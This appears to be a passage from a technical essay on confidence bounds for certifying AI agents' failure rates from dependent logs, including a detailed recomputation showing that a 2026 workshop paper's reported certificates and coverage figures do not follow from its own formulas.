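Hsu and colleagues also gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the speed of forgetting from the log alone. It applies to chains that have finitely many states and look statistically the same when run backwards. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) constructs such intervals without the second condition. Both methods require observing the states, which a record of successes and failures doesn't show. In a conversation with a language model, the next answer can depend on the entire text so far, so the full state is the whole transcript and never repeats.

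Other versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains use different measures of forgetting. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists five sets of conditions from earlier work and unifies several of them, but an evaluator still has to know how fast the process converges.

Some such knowledge is necessary. Jerison (2026), in *A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains*, explains why with a process that has two regions and rarely crosses between them. If the agent fails 1% of the time in one region and 20% in the other, a log from the first region alone looks like it came from an ordinary process with a 1% risk, whose dependence on its past fades quickly.

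Jerison's own bound lets the log do most of the work. It applies to processes that occasionally start afresh, as an agent does when someone wipes its memory, and it uses the observed lengths of the stretches between restarts. Prior knowledge about very long stretches enters only through a term that shrinks like (ln n)/n. The price is high in small samples. For 200 stretches of ten interactions each at δ = 0.05, one of the other terms alone is 55 points. (The bound covers the entire distribution of scores and not just the average, which is a harder task.)

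### Blocks separated by gaps

Mixing conditions are more general than Markov chains and require only that the distant past and the future be nearly independent. The mixing coefficient β(τ) is the largest error in the probability of any event that comes from treating everything up to some moment as independent of everything from τ steps later onward.

To use it, the evaluator cuts the log into blocks of τ interactions. The odd-numbered blocks are a gap apart, so they are almost independent of each other, and so are the even-numbered ones. With m blocks of each kind, n = 2mτ. Treating the blocks within each group as independent uses up 2(m − 1)β(τ) of the error allowance. Call the rest δ′. Applying Hoeffding's bound to each group with half of δ′ gives a radius of

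√(ln(2/δ′)/(2m)).

The evaluator has to choose τ large enough to make β(τ) tiny, but longer blocks mean fewer blocks. For the earlier process that repeats its last score with probability one half, β(τ) is at most 1/2^τ. With 10,000 interactions and δ = 0.05, blocks of 15 use 0.020 of δ and leave 333 blocks in each group, which gives a radius of 7.9 points. The Markov bound gives 2.1 points for the same process, and 10,000 independent interactions would give 1.2.

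*An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) combines blocking with a variance estimate. The leading term of its bound uses the variance of the block averages, estimated from the log. If correlations fade quickly, that variance is small even when the process takes a long time to become almost independent. The block length then matters mainly in the additive term, which shrinks like τ/n.

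That additive term is large. In the version for processes that don't change over time, it is 22τ ln(4/δ′)/n times the largest possible size of a score. In the example, this term alone is 8.1 points, even after shifting the scores to run from −1/2 to 1/2, which is more than the blocked Hoeffding radius. Mirzaei and colleagues' bound covers averages of vectors, even in infinite-dimensional spaces, but an evaluator only needs to bound an average score. Applying Maurer and Pontil's bound to the same blocks gives about 5.0 points at a failure rate of 5%.

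The evaluator still has to supply β(τ). Mirzaei and colleagues concede that for an unknown process these coefficients are "fixed largely based on plausibility". In a related argument for dependency graphs, Zhang and Amini say that it is often much easier to tell whether two data points are dependent than by how much. The company knows which interactions came from the same user but has no comparable way to know λ or β(15). Some differences between users also never fade, so a stream of interactions from a single user may not satisfy a mixing condition at all.

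### The same radius for a different quantity

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality keeps the original radius and needs neither independence nor a measure of dependence. Put the log in order and let Rᵢ be the expected score of interaction i, given everything that happened before it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof applies Hoeffding's argument one interaction at a time. Given the past, the score still lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the conditional expectation of e^(s(Rᵢ − rᵢ)) to at most e^(s²/8). Multiplying these limits together from the last interaction to the first replaces the step that used independence. Hoeffding pointed this out in 1963, and Kazuoki Azuma published the result in 1967. Many textbooks state it for differences between −1 and 1, which doubles the radius. An evaluator can use the smaller radius because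 Rᵢ − rᵢ has a range of only 1 once the past is known.

The inequality bounds the average of the Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the risk of interaction i given the earlier ones. This average can be far from the long-run risk R. The agent described earlier always fails for one customer in ten and never for the rest. If its log of 100 interactions from each of ten customers shows no failures, the certificate is 3.9%. The first interaction with each customer had a 10% risk, and after it succeeded, the other 99 had none. The average of the Rᵢ is therefore 0.1%, and the certificate holds for that average. The long-run risk is still 10%, because the agent will always fail for about one in ten new customers.

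Sometimes the average of the Rᵢ is the right quantity. If the company updated its agent every week, there is no single R for the period, and an insurer may want to know how risky the period was, apart from good or bad luck. A red team that adapts each attack to the previous answer may want the average success probability of the attacks it tried. But most readers of a safety certificate want to predict failures among new users, and the average of the Rᵢ is the wrong quantity for that.

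The certificate's meaning also depends on what counts as "the past". If an evaluator includes each prompt's text in it, Rᵢ is the agent's risk on that particular prompt, and the certificate applies to the prompts in the log, not to the population they came from.

The average of the Rᵢ equals R if the expected score is R at every step, whatever came before. This condition is weaker than independence only when scores allow partial credit, because pass-or-fail scores that meet it are fully independent. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas prove that their betting interval remains valid under this condition. They note that Gaffke's interval, previously the tightest in practice for independent scores, does not remain valid. The tightest earlier method for this kind of dependence was *STaR-Bets* (2025), whose bets are designed for a small sample of known size.

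### Two hundred users, ten interactions each

Independence between users is still the most defensible assumption for the company's log, and bounds other than Hoeffding's can also use it. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 interactions fail and ρ is 0.05, so the design effect is 1.45. A typical log would have 132 users with no failures, 46 with one, 15 with two, five with three, one with four and one with five.

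| Method, δ = 0.05 | Radius (points) | Guaranteed if users are independent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, unadjusted | 2.7 | no |
| Hoeffding on users | 8.7 | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein on user averages | 5.9 | yes |
| Relative entropy on user averages | 4.7 | yes |
| Exact limit, one random interaction per user | 3.4 | yes |
| Betting on user averages, stake of 1 | 1.9 | yes |
| Normal approximation with the design effect | 1.0 | no |

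The unadjusted radius equals 4.7 standard deviations of R̂, so the resulting certificate for this agent would almost never be too low, although a radius of this size does not guarantee that.

The empirical Bernstein bound treats the 200 user averages as the data. The variance of an average of ten scores is σ²(1 + 9ρ)/10, which is 0.0069 here, and the bound estimates it directly from the spread of the 200 averages, without requiring a value for ρ. The radius would be 5.7 points if ρ were 0 and 8.5 points if ρ were 1.

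The radius changes so little because the additive term makes up 4.3 of the 5.9 points. That term comes mostly from uncertainty about the variance, and it depends on the number of users and δ but not on ρ. The term with the variance contributes the other 1.6 points, and the two terms become equal at about 1,460 users. *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (2026), which also covers experiments that assign whole clusters to a treatment, shows a similarly slow improvement as the sample grows. Its Bernstein interval is 2.47 times as long as the normal one at n = 1,000 in the setting it plotted, and about 1.46 times as long in very large samples.

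The evaluator picks one interaction per user at random, which gives 200 independent pass-or-fail scores. If ten of them fail, the exact Clopper–Pearson limit is 8.4%. At this failure rate and sample size, the exact limit is tighter than the one from averaging all 2,000 interactions because it uses the exact distribution of the scores. But the number of failures in so small a sample varies a lot, so another random pick from the same log could give a noticeably different certificate.

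Betting on user averages uses the whole log and has no additive term. It is the same game as before, but each round uses one user's average instead of a single score. With a stake of 1, the wealth for the typical log reaches 20 at a candidate risk of 6.9%, so the radius is 1.9 points, less than a third of the empirical Bernstein radius.

A high stake gives a smaller radius when correlation is weak but a larger one when it is strong. If ρ were 1, ten users would fail every time and the other 190 would never fail, and the radius with a stake of 1 would be 8.1 points. A stake of 0.5 gives 3.2 points at ρ = 0.05 and 4.7 at ρ = 1. An evaluator who doesn't know which case to expect can put half of the starting wealth on each stake, which gives 2.2 points at ρ = 0.05 and 5.4 at ρ = 1.

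*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) proves that betting intervals are narrower than empirical Bernstein intervals in the limit of large samples, and that they come within a constant and a logarithmic term of the best possible width. The width of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas's interval approaches that of the normal interval, which is about 1.0 point for this log, so better betting could not make the interval much narrower than that.

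Many evaluators would calculate that 1.0 point directly by estimating the design effect and widening a normal interval to match. Widening Hoeffding's radius by the same factor gives 3.3 points. Both results are approximate because they rely on an estimated ρ, and the normal interval also requires enough users for the average to be nearly normally distributed. In Qiu's tests on benchmarks with few sources, intervals widened this way had 93% to 98% coverage for single attempts, but only 85% and 76% in two designs that scored the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

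With 200 users and ordinary differences between them, the approximation is probably good. It can fail if a few users have most of the failures. Suppose the agent always fails for 1% of users and fails 4% of the time for everyone else, independently from one interaction to the next, so the true risk is 5%. About 13% of logs with 200 users include nobody from that 1%. The observed failure rate is then about 4%, the estimated ρ is near zero, and the normal limit is about 4.7%. The betting certificate with a stake of 1 would be about 5.7%.

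## A published comparison on coding and browsing agents, recomputed

Zhang and Kang, in a paper at an AAAI 2026 workshop, write that Hoeffding's bound "can be overly conservative" when scores vary little or when the data show "mild dependence". (The workshop's list, Trustworthy Agentic AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026), gives the date as 27 January 2026.) They compare the bound with three alternatives on two agents. They are right about scores that vary little, but their experiment is poor evidence for this because most of the reported numbers can't come from the formulas in the paper.

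### The experiment

The coding agent was Claude Code, which worked on 1,200 programming problems from the collections HumanEval and MBPP. A run scored 1 if the program failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function, such as one that writes files. The risk therefore includes both ordinary bugs and safety violations.

For browsing, Zhang and Kang tested ChatGPT-Agent on *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of website. A run scored 1 if the agent leaked sensitive query parameters, visited an unauthorized domain or produced content that violated policy.

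The observed risk was 14.2% for coding and 8.9% for browsing. At δ = 0.05, Zhang and Kang computed four certificates. The conformal certificate is the 95% quantile of 200 held-out scores, the lowest value with at least 95% of those scores at or below it. The online conformal certificate takes the same quantile over the latest 100 scores and smooths it over time. They estimated coverage from "20 resampled trials".

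| Method | Coding: certificate | Coding: coverage | Browsing: certificate | Browsing: coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 17.1% | 95.4% | 11.7% | 96.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 15.7% | 94.9% | 10.4% | 95.0% |
| Conformal | 15.4% | 95.0% | 10.1% | 95.2% |
| Online conformal | 15.8% | 93.7% | 10.6% | 93.9% |

Zhang and Kang conclude that the alternatives are 40% to 55% tighter than Hoeffding's bound and reduce "certified risk" by an average of 47%. These percentages are reductions in the radius. The certificate itself, averaged over the two agents, falls from 14.4% to between 12.8% and 13.2%, a reduction of 8% to 11%.

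### The radii

Zhang and Kang use the two-sided Hoeffding radius, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). They report a radius of 2.9 percentage points, but the formula gives 3.9 points for 1,200 scores, so the coding certificate should be 18.1%.

Their empirical Bernstein radius is

√(2V ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n.

The paper credits this bound to Maurer and Pontil, but the constants are those of the earlier bound by Audibert and colleagues. With 14.2% failures, V is 0.122. The square-root term is 2.9 points and the additive term is 1.0, so the radius is again 3.9 points, compared with the reported 1.5. At 3.9 points, the gain over Hoeffding's bound disappears.

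A fairer comparison uses the one-sided Hoeffding radius and the constants in Maurer and Pontil's theorem, which makes both radii 3.5 points. The table adds the exact binomial limit and the same calculations for browsing, assuming one run of each of the 812 tasks.

| Radius in percentage points, δ = 0.05 | Coding, n = 1,200 | Browsing, n = 812 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, as reported | 2.9 | 2.8 |
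| Hoeffding, from the paper's formula | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Empirical Bernstein, as reported | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein, from the paper's formula | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Empirical Bernstein, Maurer and Pontil's constants | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Exact binomial limit | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The browsing column uses a guess for n, because Zhang and Kang don't give the number of browsing runs. They may also have used tasks from outside WebArena, since one of their examples is to find today's weather in Chicago, which needs a live website, and WebArena deliberately avoids those.

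They also don't state how many scores went into each coding certificate, only that they used "non-overlapping interaction batches". Batches smaller than 1,200 would make the mismatch worse. With 1,000 scores, the batch size in their timing test, their formulas give a radius of 4.3 points for Hoeffding and 4.4 for empirical Bernstein. With 200 scores, the radii are 9.6 and 13.2. At this failure rate, their empirical Bernstein radius is smaller than the Hoeffding radius only above about 1,170 scores.

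Larger batches don't explain the numbers either. A Hoeffding radius of 2.9 points requires about 2,200 scores, while an empirical Bernstein radius of 1.5 points requires about 6,000. Under the paper's formulas, the empirical Bernstein radius stays above 73% of the Hoeffding radius for coding and above about 60% for browsing, for any n. The reported ratios are lower, at 52% for coding and 54% for browsing.

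The exact limit does give a gain of the reported size. For 170 failures in 1,200 runs, the limit is 15.9%, and its radius is half the one-sided Hoeffding radius. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) write that the exact result "should always be used" for pass-or-fail losses, and they present the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration. Zhang and Kang cite that paper but leave the exact limit out of their comparison.

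The exact limit also shows that some of the reported certificates are too low for 1,200 runs. *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (Wang, 2010) recounts that a single binomial proportion has a smallest valid one-sided limit among those that rise with the count. For failures, this is the Clopper–Pearson limit of 15.9%, which is above the reported 15.7% and 15.4%. The conformal limit is 1.2 points above the average of 1,200 runs, and a limit set that way would cover the true risk in only about 88% of batches.

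### The coverage figures

At a failure rate of 14.2%, the paper's Hoeffding radius is 3.9 standard deviations of the average. Coverage should therefore be above 99.9% at any batch size, not 95.4%. For browsing, the radius is 4.8 standard deviations, and coverage should be higher still.

The reported figure also undercuts the argument it is meant to support. A bound that promises 95% coverage and delivers 95.4% is hardly conservative.

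The table is internally inconsistent even if we ignore n. Suppose a radius of 1.5 points covers the true coding risk in 94.9% of trials. If the average is roughly normal, 1.5 points is about 1.6 standard deviations, so Hoeffding's 2.9 points is about 3.2 standard deviations and would give 99.9% coverage.

Coverage measured over 20 trials must be a multiple of 5%, so a figure of 95.4% needs at least 240 trials if they come in sets of 20. Zhang and Kang may have averaged many sets, but they don't say so. A single set of 20 would be weak evidence anyway, because a method with true coverage of 90% succeeds in all 20 trials 12% of the time. Bates and colleagues used a million replicates for each setting, drawn from artificial distributions whose means they knew. Nobody knows the true risk of a real agent, and Zhang and Kang don't explain what they compared their certificates with.

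### A quantile does not limit the mean

The conformal rows have a more basic problem, since their values of 15.4% and 10.1% can't occur. Pass-or-fail scores take only two values, so their quantile is either 0 or 1. With 200 held-out scores, the 95% quantile is 0 if at most ten runs fail and 1 otherwise. At the coding agent's failure rate, about 28 runs fail, so the certificate is practically always 1. In about 97% of samples, the browsing agent's certificate is also 1.

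A certificate of 1 is useless because it means only that the next run's score will be at most 1, which is true of every run. When fewer than 5% of runs fail, the quantile is instead too low. It is then usually 0, as it is for the company's coding agent, and 0 is always too low a limit on the risk. The quantile can still be too low when runs get partial credit. If 96% of runs score 0.1 and the rest score 1, the mean is 0.136 but the 95% quantile is 0.1.

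The quantile is slightly too low even as a limit on the next score. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) includes a small correction that Zhang and Kang's formula lacks. With 200 scores, the correction selects the 191st smallest instead of the 190th. Without the correction, the guarantee is 94.5% instead of 95%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method from quantiles to expected losses, but the guarantee still averages over calibration sets. For losses of at most 1, their rule accepts a setting if (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at or below the target. An agent with 170 failures in 1,200 runs would meet any target down to 171/1,201, or 14.2%, which is almost the same as its observed failure rate. Used as a certificate, a bound computed this way would be below the true risk in nearly half of all batches. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025)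 criticizes the rule for considering only an expectation, and gives an example in which the rule estimates an expected loss of 0.45 when the true value is 0.50.

Some methods with "conformal" in their name do limit the mean with high probability. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses "conformal generation risk" for the Hoeffding–Bentkus limit, which would be 16.4% for the coding scores. Kang led that work, but Zhang and Kang use almost the same name for a quantile. They may have applied the quantile to batch averages instead of single scores, which could produce values like 15.4%. But that would limit the average of the next batch, and their paper describes no such step.

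The online version has the same problem. Its quantile is 0 if at most five of the latest 100 runs failed and 1 otherwise. At the observed failure rates, the smoothed certificate would therefore average over 99% for coding and about 89% for browsing. Each new quantile has a weight of 0.2, so one window with six failures would raise a certificate from 10.6% to 28.5%. Zhang and Kang report increases of only 2 to 3 percentage points when the browsing agent met riskier conditions.

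### The claim about dependence

Zhang and Kang describe the browsing runs as having "higher temporal correlation due to multi-turn tool calls", and conclude that the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds remain valid but slightly conservative. They don't report values for the correlation, cluster size or design effect. Correlated calls within a task don't by themselves make the scores of different tasks dependent, because each task gets a single score. The scores become dependent if, for example, the agent carries memory from one task to the next.

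Zhang and Kang call Hoeffding's bound conservative under mild dependence, but shortly afterward they write that concentration bounds become "less reliable when interactions are correlated". For positive correlation, the second statement is the correct one. The empirical Bernstein bound, which they propose as a remedy, also requires independence.

The comparison includes none of the bounds for dependent data. The online method comes closest. Zhang and Kang cite a result on how its coverage degrades as dependence grows, but they don't estimate the dependence. The method's reported coverage is below 95% for both agents.

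WebArena would have allowed a real test, because its tasks are already grouped by template. Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates, such as creating an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and filled each in about 3.3 ways on average. They note that tasks from one template can require different steps, so the correlation may be well below 1. Even if all tasks from the same template succeeded or failed together, the design effect would be about 3.4 for templates of equal size. In that case, at a failure rate of 8.9%, the one-sided Hoeffding certificate for 812 tasks would cover the true risk about 99% of the time. The exact limit, calculated as if the tasks were independent, would cover it about 84% of the time.

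Hoeffding's bound may well have been conservative on the browsing tasks because failures were rare, not because of any dependence. A certificate that assumes only that the templates are independent would need a radius of at least 7.9 points, compared with 4.3.

Evaluators can test the claim about variance with little more than the individual scores and the batch sizes. To measure coverage, they could collect a large pool of runs, treat its average as the true risk and draw 10,000 random batches from it. At 95% coverage, the standard error of the measured coverage would be 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 batches, compared with 4.9 with 20 trials.

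Evaluators could test the effect of dependence between tasks separately by running the same tasks in many random orders, once with the agent's memory wiped after each task and once with it kept, and comparing how often the certificate is too low. Sampling whole templates instead of single tasks would show the effect of shared templates.

Mustahsan and colleagues, at the same workshop, showed that measuring correlation in agent runs is feasible. They found correlations between repeated runs of the same question of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of retrieving and combining facts from several documents. Their estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but took at least 32 on complex reasoning. Because these correlations are between runs of the same question, they can't replace the missing correlation between different browsing tasks.
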